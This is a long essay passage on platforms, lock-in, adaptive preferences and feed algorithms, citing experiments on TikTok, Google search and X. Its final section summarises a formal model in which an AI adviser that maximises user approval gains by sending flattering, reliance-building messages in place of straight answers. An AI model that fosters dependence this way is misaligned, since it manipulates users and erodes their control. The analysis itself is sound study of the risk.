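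Some of Locke's interpreters doubt that the man's will plays any part in his staying in the locked room, since the lock would have kept him there anyway. One reply is that his staying has two causes, each sufficient by itself. Platforms raise a practical version of this problem, because counting the users who stay doesn't show how many like the service and how many just find it too hard to leave. To tell them apart, someone has to make leaving easier or offer people money to leave. Economists have done roughly this with social media and search engines.

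Most platforms do let people leave, though. Ruth could delete her social media app in a minute, but she would lose something by leaving, and some people would lose more than others.

### Why changing one's wants doesn't open a door

Thomas Hobbes thought that a closed door doesn't reduce a person's freedom until that person wants to use it. His opponent, Bishop John Bramhall, asked about a man who is deciding whether to play tennis and doesn't know that someone has shut the door of the court. Hobbes answered that the door is no impediment until the man has a will to play. Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, contrasts this with the view of the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin that freedom depends on how many doors are open to a person, and how far, including doors the person doesn't choose.

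Berlin argues that if freedom only meant that nobody blocks what a person wants to do, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to go out: "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free". Since this is absurd, freedom must also require that nobody blocks the options a person doesn't want.

Pettit puts the difference in terms of probabilities. Suppose the prisoner can try to leave or stay in his cell. On Hobbes's view, the risk to his freedom is

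P(leave) × P(interference if he leaves) + P(stay) × P(interference if he stays).

The jailer always stops the prisoner from leaving and never interferes if he stays, so the two probabilities of interference are 1 and 0. The sum is therefore the probability that the prisoner tries to leave. If he would try half the time, his risk of interference is 0.5. If he learns to love his cell, it falls to 0, although the jailer and the lock haven't changed. Berlin instead requires each probability of interference to be low on its own. The probability for leaving is still 1, so the prisoner is still unfree.

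In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit argues that Berlin must go further. If the jailer grows fond of the prisoner and would now let him out, both probabilities are low, but only because of the jailer's goodwill. If that were enough for freedom, the prisoner could free himself by flattery, which Pettit finds as absurd as freeing himself by resigning himself to prison. Pettit therefore wants the probabilities to be low even if the jailer turns hostile, which is possible only if there is no powerful doorkeeper. He draws the same conclusion about the kind master.

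Pettit's extension is less compelling than Berlin's original argument. A prisoner who learns to love his cell still can't leave it, but one who charms the jailer into unlocking the door can. A follower of Berlin could reasonably call the unlocked door a gain in freedom, because it changes the prisoner's circumstances and not just his attitude. Pettit can answer that the jailer may lock the door again whenever he likes, but this will mainly persuade people who already think unused power reduces freedom.

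The gilded cage argument relies only on Berlin's point that being satisfied with one option doesn't make the others available. Satisfaction doesn't show that the others are unavailable, either. Losing all interest in travel doesn't make a monk a prisoner, and he may be wiser than people who are keen to travel. Whether his adapted preference deserves less weight than other people's preferences is a separate question.

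### A phone, and an assistant that remembers

An iPhone shows messages from other iPhones in blue bubbles and messages from Android phones in green. Teenagers in particular have attached a stigma to green. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this stigma could increase demand for the iPhone without making it a better phone, because buyers want to avoid green bubbles. The paper gives this as an illustration and doesn't measure the effect.

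An iPhone owner with ten years of photographs, a drawer of accessories and a family group chat gets real benefits from her phone, would lose some of them by switching, and depends on Apple's decisions about how everything works. If she would like a cheaper phone but dreads disrupting the family chat, she is in an ordinary case of lock-in and knows it. If everything works so well that she hasn't looked at another phone for eight years, she has also lost the wish to leave, so she meets all four conditions for a gilded cage.

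Owners can make a platform harder to leave without adding any benefits. The policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) points out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X doesn't show them full threads. A company can win users this way because it makes life worse for people who stay away. A regulator could object to such features and leave the rest of the product alone.

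An AI assistant with a long memory would be harder to regulate in this way. Suppose that over the last three years Ruth's assistant has stored details about her bad back, her quarrel with her sister and the way she likes to write to patients. She no longer has to explain these things, but she would have to explain them again if she moved to a competitor. The developer decides what the assistant remembers, how it uses those memories and what Ruth pays. Each conversation adds to the memories that make the assistant more useful to her than a newcomer could be, so she would lose more by leaving and has less reason to look elsewhere.

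Leaving would be much easier if Ruth could export her memories in a file that a rival assistant could read. She also wouldn't need her friends to move with her, as she would with a social network. Her habits would still make it hard to switch, as would any skills she has lost while using the assistant. If she could take her memories with her and still kept the assistant, that would be fairly good evidence that she stays because she likes it.

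### The price of quitting alone and of quitting together

Bursztyn and colleagues measured how much other people's presence on a social network keeps users there. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students to put a price on deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Their main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to quit alone. To encourage honest answers, they told students that a computer would draw a random amount. A student selected for the study would be paid that amount to quit, but only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for. Exaggerating would therefore not raise the payment and could lose the student a deal worth taking.

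The researchers then described a much larger study in which they would ask all participating students at the same university to quit for money, and asked again how much each student would need to be paid. Finally, they asked students to imagine deciding for everyone, either leaving things as they were or having every participant's account deactivated, including their own. Those who chose deactivation then learned how much money they would have to give up for it, in steps of $20.

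| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| Quitting when the others are also asked to | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Deactivating everyone's account | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

About nine in ten users wanted money to quit alone, but 60 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users would have paid to get everyone off, themselves included. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. These users are worse off than if the platform didn't exist, but being the only one to leave would make them worse off still. When asked why they still used the platform, users who wished it didn't exist most often cited the fear of missing out (76 percent for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok).

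In the same kind of experiment, users of map apps placed a large positive value on the apps' existence, and only 5 percent said they would prefer a world without them. This makes it less likely that the students simply disliked technology companies or other people's screen time.

In the middle row of the table, about 70 percent of users still wanted money to quit, even when they knew that the researchers would ask everybody else to quit too. This complicates the idea that users only need to get organised. Some may have wanted to be among the few with access, and others may use the apps mainly to follow the wider world. Bursztyn and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by staying, whatever the others do, although they would all prefer that everybody left. If that comparison is right, telling users that the others are willing to leave may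 not be enough to persuade them to leave.

Users also disagreed more than the averages show. The median Instagram user would have needed about $10 to accept a shutdown, so most users in that sample weren't in the trap. The survey answers don't fully match the prices either. Only 33 percent of TikTok users said they would rather live in a world without TikTok, while 60 percent would have paid for a month without it on campus. A month's break for one's classmates is a smaller change than abolishing the app, but the gap is a reason not to treat 60 percent as the share of users who want TikTok gone.

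Selection is a bigger problem. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and the people most attached to the apps may well have refused. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent still said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The mass deactivation never happened, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their instructions came close to deception. Instagram participants put the chance of the mass deactivation happening at 45 percent on average, and those who thought it more likely were no fonder of the platform. Some of the researchers have since founded a company, Nomo, that encourages groups to spend time away from social media together, so they have a commercial interest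 in the idea.

Many students who didn't use the apps would also have paid to get the others off them. The share was 83 percent for TikTok and 56 percent for Instagram, though only 25 students in the Instagram sample didn't use it. People who stay off a platform can also be worse off when everyone else is on it.

### Paying people to try another search engine

Google has about 90 percent of the search market worldwide. Fear of missing out can't explain this share, because a search engine works just as well if none of the user's friends use it. Google attributes its share to having the best product and says competition is "only a click away". An American court ruled in 2024 that Google is a monopolist and has behaved anticompetitively. The court also found that Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android devices.

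In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested the competing explanations on desktop computers in 2024. They recruited Americans from an online survey panel and had them install a browser extension that recorded their searches. They randomly assigned the final sample of 1,461 people, nearly all Google users, to different groups.

One group had to choose a default search engine and got help changing the settings. Only 1.2 percent of its Google users chose Bing, Microsoft's search engine. If Google's users had been staying mainly because switching was a nuisance, many more should have left once the nuisance was gone.

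The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks, then had them choose a default search engine without payment. At $10, 58 percent of Google users switched, and 33 percent of those who switched kept Bing afterwards. When the researchers asked people why they had stayed with Bing, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said they had got used to it (they could give both answers). The experiment can't fully separate learning about a product from forming a habit, which are different reasons for keeping it.

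Many people cared little about which search engine they used. Those offered $1 for the two weeks moved 31 percent of their searches to Bing. Those given the highest offer, $25, moved only 74 percent, so some people strongly prefer Google.

Another group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days and got no reminder to change it back. Two months later, Bing's share among those who had complied was still 46 percent. Of those who had kept it, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, while 38 percent said they wanted to keep Bing. From all these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching is negligible but that about a third of users never pay attention to the choice.

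Their participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and switching may be harder on a phone, where Ruth searches. Three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google, though the results don't especially favor either company.

### Whether people stay because the service is better

The strongest objection to the gilded cage argument is that people stay with a platform because it serves them better than the alternatives. Choosing the best available option is an exercise of freedom, and calling the result a cage is condescending.

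For search, the first part of this reply is largely right, since barriers to leaving are not the main reason most people stay with Google. Of the Google users in the study, 61 percent rated Google a lot better than Bing. In a simulation based on the experiment, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, which leaves Google with about three-quarters of the market. Consumers gained only $6 a year each.

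But Bing's share also more than doubled in the simulation, and the Google users who rated Bing so poorly mostly had little experience of it, so their choice was sincere but poorly informed. Allcott and colleagues think that the default on Chrome, Google's own browser, matters mainly because it keeps people from ever finding out what Bing is like. A platform can keep such users without making it very hard to leave.

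For social media, the reply fails for a different reason. Economists normally infer from people's use of a product that its existence makes them better off, but the students in the trap are a counterexample. They chose their best available option and would have paid to have the platform shut down for everyone. They used TikTok by free choice in the ordinary sense, but that choice was not an endorsement. However, 40 percent of the TikTok users and 54 percent of the Instagram users would not have paid for a shutdown, and anyone who imposed one for the others' sake would be exercising a good deal of power over them. In their policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues would rather have rules against features that punish non-users than a broad ban for adults.

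Neither experiment found the complete gilded cage that the argument about platforms requires, in which people are content and would also lose a lot by leaving. The students would lose a lot, but some still want the platform gone despite its comforts, and they could put a price on that when asked. The Google users are content but would lose almost nothing by leaving. Ruth, whose assistant has a long memory, is a more plausible example than either group, though her case is still conjecture.

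Acting on a preference isn't enough to make the choice of a service free, since Locke's man, who stays willingly in a locked room, also does what he wants. Someone who goes back to Google after using Bing for two weeks has a much better claim to have chosen freely. Google can still rearrange her results, but she has some protection against that power because she can leave easily and knows what she would be leaving for.

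How well users are protected depends on whether they leave when the service gets worse. Allcott and colleagues paid people to try Bing and, for some of them, secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each page. These users gave Bing lower ratings, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That drop is statistically indistinguishable from no change, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. According to the court's 2024 ruling, Google's internal experiments suggested that it could make its results significantly worse without losing significant revenue. A company in that position has little reason to fear that users will leave.

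Moving people off the service they are used to doesn't always benefit them. In the researchers' simulation, making Bing the default on every browser raised its share by 39 percentage points but left consumers $73 a year worse off on average, because many who strongly preferred Google never switched back. When Bing was the default only at first and the browser later asked people to choose, Google's share fell by 15 percentage points and consumers were about as well off as before.

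## Preferences and beliefs shaped by the system itself

Many of the people who were paid to try Bing and then kept it said they had got used to it. If two weeks with a service can change what people want, long use of a platform may have helped to make its users satisfied, which makes it less clear that satisfied users have consented to anything. The fourth premise of the argument about platforms starts from this worry that the systems shape what people want and believe.

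### Power over what people want

Political scientists used to study power mainly by looking at who got their way. Robert Dahl went through a series of public decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, noted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed, and counted the people with the most successes as the most influential. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep an issue from coming up for decision. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, whose central essay dates from 1974, calls these the one-dimensional and two-dimensional views. He adds a third dimension, in which powerful people influence what others want and believe, so that nobody has a complaint to raise.

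Suppose the owner of Ruth's feed decides to show less local news. In the first dimension, users protest and the company overrules them. In the second, users complain to each other but have no way to raise it with the company. In the third, Ruth loses interest in the local council over the following year, so she has no complaint. A researcher who looks only for conflict would find none, just as if Ruth had never cared about the council.

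Lukes borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, widows and widowers answered a survey about their health. Women had significantly worse health and nutrition than men, but only 2.5 percent of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5 percent of the widowers.

These answers suggest that contentment can be a poor guide to how people are doing. They don't show who taught the widows to expect so little, or whether anybody did. Lukes agrees that such claims need evidence, and he complains that words like "socialization" often hide the lack of an explanation. John Stuart Mill came closer to explaining how people learn to accept their position in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). He argued that Victorian wives depended on their husbands for every privilege, that girls learned from their earliest years that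 a good woman submits, and that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one". He also noticed that more and more women saw through this, so their beliefs were never completely shaped by it.

If people's stated wants don't determine their real interests, Lukes has to explain what does. Marcuse had the same difficulty with false needs. The political scientist Nelson Polsby warned that an observer who can assign "real" interests to people can dismiss any disagreement as delusion, so that no evidence could count against the theory. Lukes answered that people reveal their real interests when they choose relatively independently of the other party's power. He cites women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped valuing traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Another critic, Ted Benton, asked how anyone could know when enough of the power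 had gone for people's choices to count, a question that also faces researchers who switch off a feed algorithm.

A feed can change Ruth's tastes without interfering with her in Pettit's sense, and Lukes accepts that power can shape what people want without anyone intending it. Shaping tastes is therefore not domination by itself, but it weakens the argument that the owners' power is acceptable because users are happy.

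### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 2016), first published in 1983, uses the fable to argue against the utilitarian idea that satisfying people's wants is the measure of justice. By that measure, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced he couldn't have them, so his not wanting them can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have.

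People can also adjust their wants on purpose. A Stoic or a Buddhist who trains himself to want less is shaping his own character, whereas a blind mechanism changes the fox without his knowledge. The *Preface* (2016) to the reissued book draws this contrast and admits that the fable is slightly inaccurate. The fox falsely believes that the grapes are sour, but someone with an adaptive preference might know that they are sweet and just not want them. Tasting a grape would correct the fox's belief, but it might not make that person want grapes again.

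Some platform users may resemble the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A man who would like more privacy, but whose friends all use apps that collect his data, may come to think privacy overrated. Feeds probably change tastes more often by showing people something until they like it. If Ruth comes to enjoy home renovation videos because the app keeps showing them, she has acquired a taste without resigning herself to anything. Satisfying that taste may be good for her, as eating olives is for people who have learned to like them.

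Elster and Lukes disagree about whether the powerful can produce adaptive preferences in others. Elster finds it implausible that rulers could deliberately instil resignation, because he thinks trying to produce it is self-defeating, as when an insomniac stays awake by trying to fall asleep. He adds that even if resignation is useful to rulers, its usefulness doesn't explain why it exists unless someone identifies a feedback mechanism. Lukes sees no reason why manipulation couldn't instil resignation, and he thinks a suitable feedback mechanism may well exist.

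A feed that ranks posts by engagement contains a feedback mechanism. The company measures what keeps users scrolling, and its software shows them more of it, without anyone having to plan what users will want. This helps explain why feeds hold people's attention, but it explains less well why anyone would be content with the company's power. The software responds to scrolling, and people also scroll when they are bored or angry.

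### Persuasion, manipulation and hypernudges

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out why they chose as they did. But people usually know when somebody is coercing them or trying to persuade them with reasons. Deception is one form of manipulation. For example, a man might get his partner to clean the house by pretending that her mother is about to visit.

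Under this definition, only some nudges are manipulative. Nudges are changes that steer people's choices without forbidding anything or altering the incentives much. Susser and colleagues don't consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps shoppers think. They find it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers when it puts the healthy food at eye level, because the placement relies on a bias that the customers don't notice. They add that some manipulation may be justified by its benefits.

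The legal scholar Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, uses the term for data-driven nudges that keep adjusting to each person and to trends across the whole population. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, follows the car and the traffic, and works out new directions if the driver ignores the first ones. A speed hump can't adjust, so it slows down an ambulance as much as any other vehicle. Hypernudges can also reach far more people at once. One change by Facebook can affect millions, while a speed hump affects a car or two.

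Google Maps also shows that a hypernudge can be harmless. The driver picks the destination, wants to get there quickly and knows that she is following directions. Yeung worries more about systems whose designers have their own goals. She argues that Google's search results steer people toward using Google's own applications, which increases the value of its advertising space. She doesn't think a privacy notice and the user's agreement are enough to make this legitimate.

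Facebook once deliberately altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users, without telling them, to find out whether the emotions in posts they saw affected what they posted. It is debatable whether this exploited a weakness. Facebook defended the research as an effort to make its content more relevant and engaging, and later admitted that it had handled the study badly. Ordinary ranking is harder to call manipulation, because users know that software picks the posts, the company may not be trying to instill any particular belief, and a post that changes someone's mind may contain a good argument.

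An adaptive preference can form without anyone influencing the person, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Lukes's third dimension of power requires somebody powerful whose position benefits from what others want, but that person needn't have a plan. Manipulation requires both a plan and concealment. A hypernudge, such as a navigation app's suggested route, has a designer, but the designer may be open about it, and it may change only a driver's next turn and not her deeper wants. Persuasion can change people's wants as deeply as any of these, but people can examine the reasons they are given and reject them.

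### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The algorithmic feed selected and ordered posts, including some from accounts the user didn't follow. The chronological feed showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The final sample was 4,965 people.

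About three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest on the chronological feed, so the researchers were in effect running two experiments. About half of the roughly 1,200 people on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the other 3,760 or so switched it off. The researchers compared each group of switchers with people who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

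| After seven weeks | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched algorithm on | Change from switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | −1.6 points |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | −1.0 points |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | −0.8 points |
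| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +0.2 points |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of the changes in the last column is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), which is small compared with the ordinary differences between people. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on how much they preferred their own party to the other. The estimated effect of switching it on was −0.004 standard deviations. Party loyalty may be too stable to shift in a few weeks.

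A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see with the algorithm on and with it off. With it on, the share of posts from news organizations fell from 27 to 11 percent, and the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. The share of conservative posts rose from about 15 to 17 percent, and the share of liberal posts rose from 32 to 33 percent.

Switching the algorithm off may not have undone its effects because people still saw posts from the accounts it had led them to follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

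This explanation is plausible but not certain. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the study. People who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But Gauthier and colleagues accept that a trait like a desire for control could explain both why people choose the chronological feed and how they react to the algorithmic one.

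The results don't show that Elon Musk tilted the ranking. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing posts long before he bought the company, and the experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which happened to be more conservative content in that setting. If so, X shaped its users' opinions without manipulating them, because nobody intended the result.

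The experiment also provides more evidence about people's opinions than about their consent to the power of X's owner. Switching the algorithm on increased participants' engagement with X and changed some of their views of Trump and Ukraine, but the researchers found no significant effect on how satisfied participants were with their lives.

### Why Facebook's users didn't change their minds

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, which academics ran with Meta on its platforms Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. They moved consenting users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and more from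 moderate friends. But they showed no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject study designs only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings. But it still controlled the platforms. Critics later pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed during the experiment, so the researchers were comparing the chronological feed with one that kept changing.

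The findings from Meta and X are compatible, because Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed, and leaving one on X had no measurable effect on attitudes either. Facebook users may have chosen some of their groups and pages because the algorithm had suggested them, and a chronological feed would have kept showing posts from them. Experiments in which people quit Facebook altogether fit this explanation fairly well. Quitting in 2018 reduced political polarization. Quitting before the 2020 election seems to have reduced votes for Trump, though that effect missed the significance threshold set in advance.

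This remains a hypothesis for Facebook, because Guess and colleagues didn't switch an algorithm on for people who had been without one. Facebook's algorithm may never have influenced political attitudes much. X in 2023 was a different platform with a different owner, and its users talked about politics a lot.

Benton's question to Lukes applies to both experiments. Switching off an algorithm removes one part of a company's influence but leaves the contacts and habits that people have already formed. People's views after three months without the algorithm may differ from the views they would have held if they had never used it.

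### Small effects on many people

Even taken at face value, the effects on X are modest. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who found the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, so most people would probably have given the same answer on either feed. The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. A sceptic can fairly say that the algorithm probably isn't the reason any given user of X holds her opinions.

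This result is good evidence against the claim that feeds create people's beliefs and preferences. It is weaker evidence against the claim that owners have power over the public as a whole, since a shift of a few percentage points could decide a close election. But it would be rash to apply the result to everyone on X, because the shift appeared among active users who had previously avoided the algorithm, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade over several years.

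Measuring the effects of an existing algorithm also doesn't show the most that its owner could do. Gauthier and colleagues mention another experiment, in which independent researchers moved posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents up or down in X's feed. This changed how people felt about the other party, although switching the algorithm on or off did not. Performative power is a separate quantity, defined as how far a firm could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm.

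### What separates a feed from an upbringing

Ruth's parents shaped her far more than any feed has. They gave her a language, her first ideas about God and her views on punctuality, all before she was able to object. Lukes accepts that people's considered beliefs rest on countless others that they take for granted. If outside influence alone made satisfaction worthless as evidence, nobody's satisfaction would count. The fourth premise therefore needs a way to distinguish troubling influences from ordinary ones.

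The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a government's justification for its power doesn't count if that coercive power produced the acceptance. For example, a state that has brainwashed its citizens can't cite their loyalty to justify itself. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that this test doesn't reliably detect domination. Some citizens may accept a state's account of itself because its power over other people has become part of their own identity. The test misses their circular reasoning because the state hasn't coerced them into it.

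Aytac's distinction applies to platforms. If a feed has produced Ruth's approval of its owner's power, her approval is poor evidence that the power is acceptable, but it isn't evidence that it is unacceptable. Williams was also concerned with cases where power is the only reason people accept something, but Ruth has other reasons to like her feed, such as her friend's baby.

One could also tell people how something influenced them and ask whether they still endorse the result. The fox would fail this test. Once he realized that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he would have no reason to go on believing they were sour. A woman who learns that her love of the piano began with her mother's scheming can often go on loving it. But people who discover they were manipulated tend to feel played, as Susser and colleagues put it.

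Asking whether a person endorses an influence after learning of it is a less reliable test when the influence has been thorough. Suppose a man follows several conservative activists because X's algorithm showed him their posts, and he is glad when he finds out. He may have discovered people who say what he always thought, or their posts may have changed the standards by which he judges them. He would endorse the influence either way, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. He also has to believe that he was influenced, which can be hard when the opinion feels like his own, as it might after he writes an essay with biased suggestions from an AI.

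Another possible dividing line is whether somebody exerted the influence for their own gain, but ordinary relationships can also involve such gain. The husbands Mill described gained from their wives' submissiveness, while Google Maps generally takes drivers where they want to go. Yet a baker also profits from her customers' fondness for bread, and many parents have taught their children to be quiet so that the parents could have some peace.

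A more informative question is whether the influence would have been different if only the user's interests had counted. A feed designed purely for Ruth's benefit would probably still show her the baby, but it might leave out the argument about the bus lane. To apply this test, someone has to decide what is good for Ruth, which raises the problem with real interests again. Owners who shape opinion by accident also fail the test, though they are easier to forgive than those who do it deliberately.

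Parents usually face some checks from relatives, teachers and courts, and most children eventually meet other families and learn to argue with their own. But an adult on X also reads other things and talks to colleagues, and no feed has been her only influence since birth. Ruth knows who her parents are and roughly what they wanted her to believe, but she could hardly say which of her interests began with a ranking decision. Gauthier and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers and random assignment to detect such an influence on X, and even they can't say which of those people the algorithm changed.

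## How reliance on an adviser becomes loss of control

An AI assistant that only gives advice seems to leave its user in charge, because she can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, accepts this for any single answer and asks whether it stays true over a long relationship. The paper proves theorems about an imaginary person and adviser, and has no data about real assistants. It is useful because it replaces a vague worry about depending on a machine with quantities that a reader can check.

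### From directions to habit

Oberman gives the example of a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows its directions turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, so nobody has shaped her preferences, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

The model calls her reliance ε (epsilon). In each round she does what the advice directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. At ε = 0 she ignores the assistant, and at ε = 1 it might as well be driving. Reliance changes from one round to the next like this:

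ε(t+1) = (1−δ)ε(t) + η(1−ε(t))

Here ε(t) is her reliance in round t, and δ (delta) is the share of it that fades each round. η (eta) is how strongly a message builds reliance, which is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging one. The last factor, 1−ε(t), is the share of her behaviour that is still independent, so a message of the same strength adds less reliance as her reliance grows.

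Suppose reliance never fades and every message has η = 0.01. Starting from zero, reliance is 0.01 after one round, 0.0199 after two and about 0.63 after a hundred. If one percent of it also fades each round (δ = 0.01), it levels off at η/(η+δ) = 0.5.

Oberman deliberately omits the quality of the advice from the equation so that the results hold whatever the advice is worth, but a real driver would probably rely less on an assistant that kept sending her into dead ends. Reliance also doesn't always grow visibly with use. In a five-week experiment in 2024, which *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up, one of the two groups reported more attachment to the AI and more satisfaction with it, but neither reported a measurable rise in dependency. Five weeks may be too short, and people may judge their own dependence poorly, but the result is a reason to treat the equation as an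 assumption.

### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by the value she can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. To calculate it, let her choose the best plan for the rounds in which she acts on her own, then let the adviser send the messages that are worst for her:

W(x, ε) = max over her plans, min over the adviser's messages, of V

V is the total value of what happens, judged by her own standards, with later rounds counting for less. Her present situation is x, and W is what she is sure to get from there.

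In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy alternative worth 0. Without an adviser, she always does the hard task. The worst adviser recommends the easy alternative every time, and she follows the advice in a fraction ε of rounds, which measures her reliance. She can therefore guarantee herself an average of 1−ε per round, or 0.7 if her reliance is 0.3.

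This quantifies Pettit's idea that unused power can dominate, because the minimum covers everything the adviser could say, including what it never says. Suppose the adviser is kind and always recommends the hard task. She then gets 1 every round, as she would alone, but her guarantee is still 0.7. If the adviser stopped being kind, she would still follow its advice in three rounds out of ten.

Oberman proves that more reliance never raises the guarantee, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. This is because an adviser with more influence can always imitate one with less by using the extra influence to tell her to carry on as she was. A chatbot easily meets the condition on recommendations because it can produce almost any text.

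A low guarantee shows how much a person stands to lose if the checks on her adviser fail, but how good those checks are has to be assessed separately. The guarantee is therefore not quite a measure of domination, which Pettit defines in terms of unchecked power. The calculation holds reliance fixed, so it assumes that she keeps following disastrous advice at the same rate for ever and never notices, complains or tries another assistant, all of which would be checks on the assistant's power. A patient who does whatever a good doctor tells her would also have a low guarantee, even though a doctor who abused her trust could lose the right to practise.

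### Losses that remain after the advice stops

Deleting the assistant would restore the driver's guarantee in the model, since her reliance would drop to zero. It would not undo anything she had already done on its advice. Oberman therefore splits the total loss:

loss = what her situation has already lost + what future reliance puts at risk − credit for actual help

Part of a person's loss of control to an adviser is already built into her situation. This part is the difference between what she could have achieved alone at the start and what she could achieve alone now. Another part comes from future reliance, and is the difference between what she could achieve alone from now on and what she can guarantee while she relies on the adviser.

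Ruth turned down a job in another city after her assistant advised against it. If that was a mistake, she can't get the job back by deleting the assistant, because somebody else has it. By contrast, a man who lets an assistant pick every film he watches has a reliance close to 1, but he has lost at most some evenings so far.

Even slight reliance can do lasting damage if the adviser is hostile and some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a person follows advice only 5 percent of the time, but the adviser can use any of those occasions to put her in a bad situation she can't get out of. If the adviser tries this in every round, her chance of still being in the good situation after n rounds is 0.95^n, which is about 60 percent after ten rounds and under 5 percent after sixty. Real people would usually catch on well before the sixtieth attempt, but because the risk accumulates, low reliance at any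 one moment isn't much comfort.

The total loss can be misleading because it includes a credit for the adviser's help. When the kind adviser recommends the hard task, this credit exactly cancels the lost guarantee, so the total loss is zero. Someone who cares only about results will accept that answer, but anyone who shares Pettit's complaint has to look at the guarantee separately.

### Why approval can reward dependence

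Oberman's explanation for why an adviser would build reliance is that doing so may increase its user's approval, if that is what it maximises.

In each round, the adviser can give a straight answer or send a message that builds the user's reliance. The straight answer is more useful and earns c more approval in that round. But a user who already defers to the adviser second-guesses it less and rates the same answer higher, so each unit of reliance adds α to approval. The adviser's patience, γ (gamma), is the weight it puts on the next round's approval relative to this round's.

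A reliance-building message therefore works like an investment. It costs c now and raises reliance by η(1−ε). If reliance doesn't fade, the message adds αη(1−ε) to the approval in every later round, and those rounds together have a weight of γ/(1−γ). Building reliance pays when

αη(1−ε) × γ/(1−γ) > c

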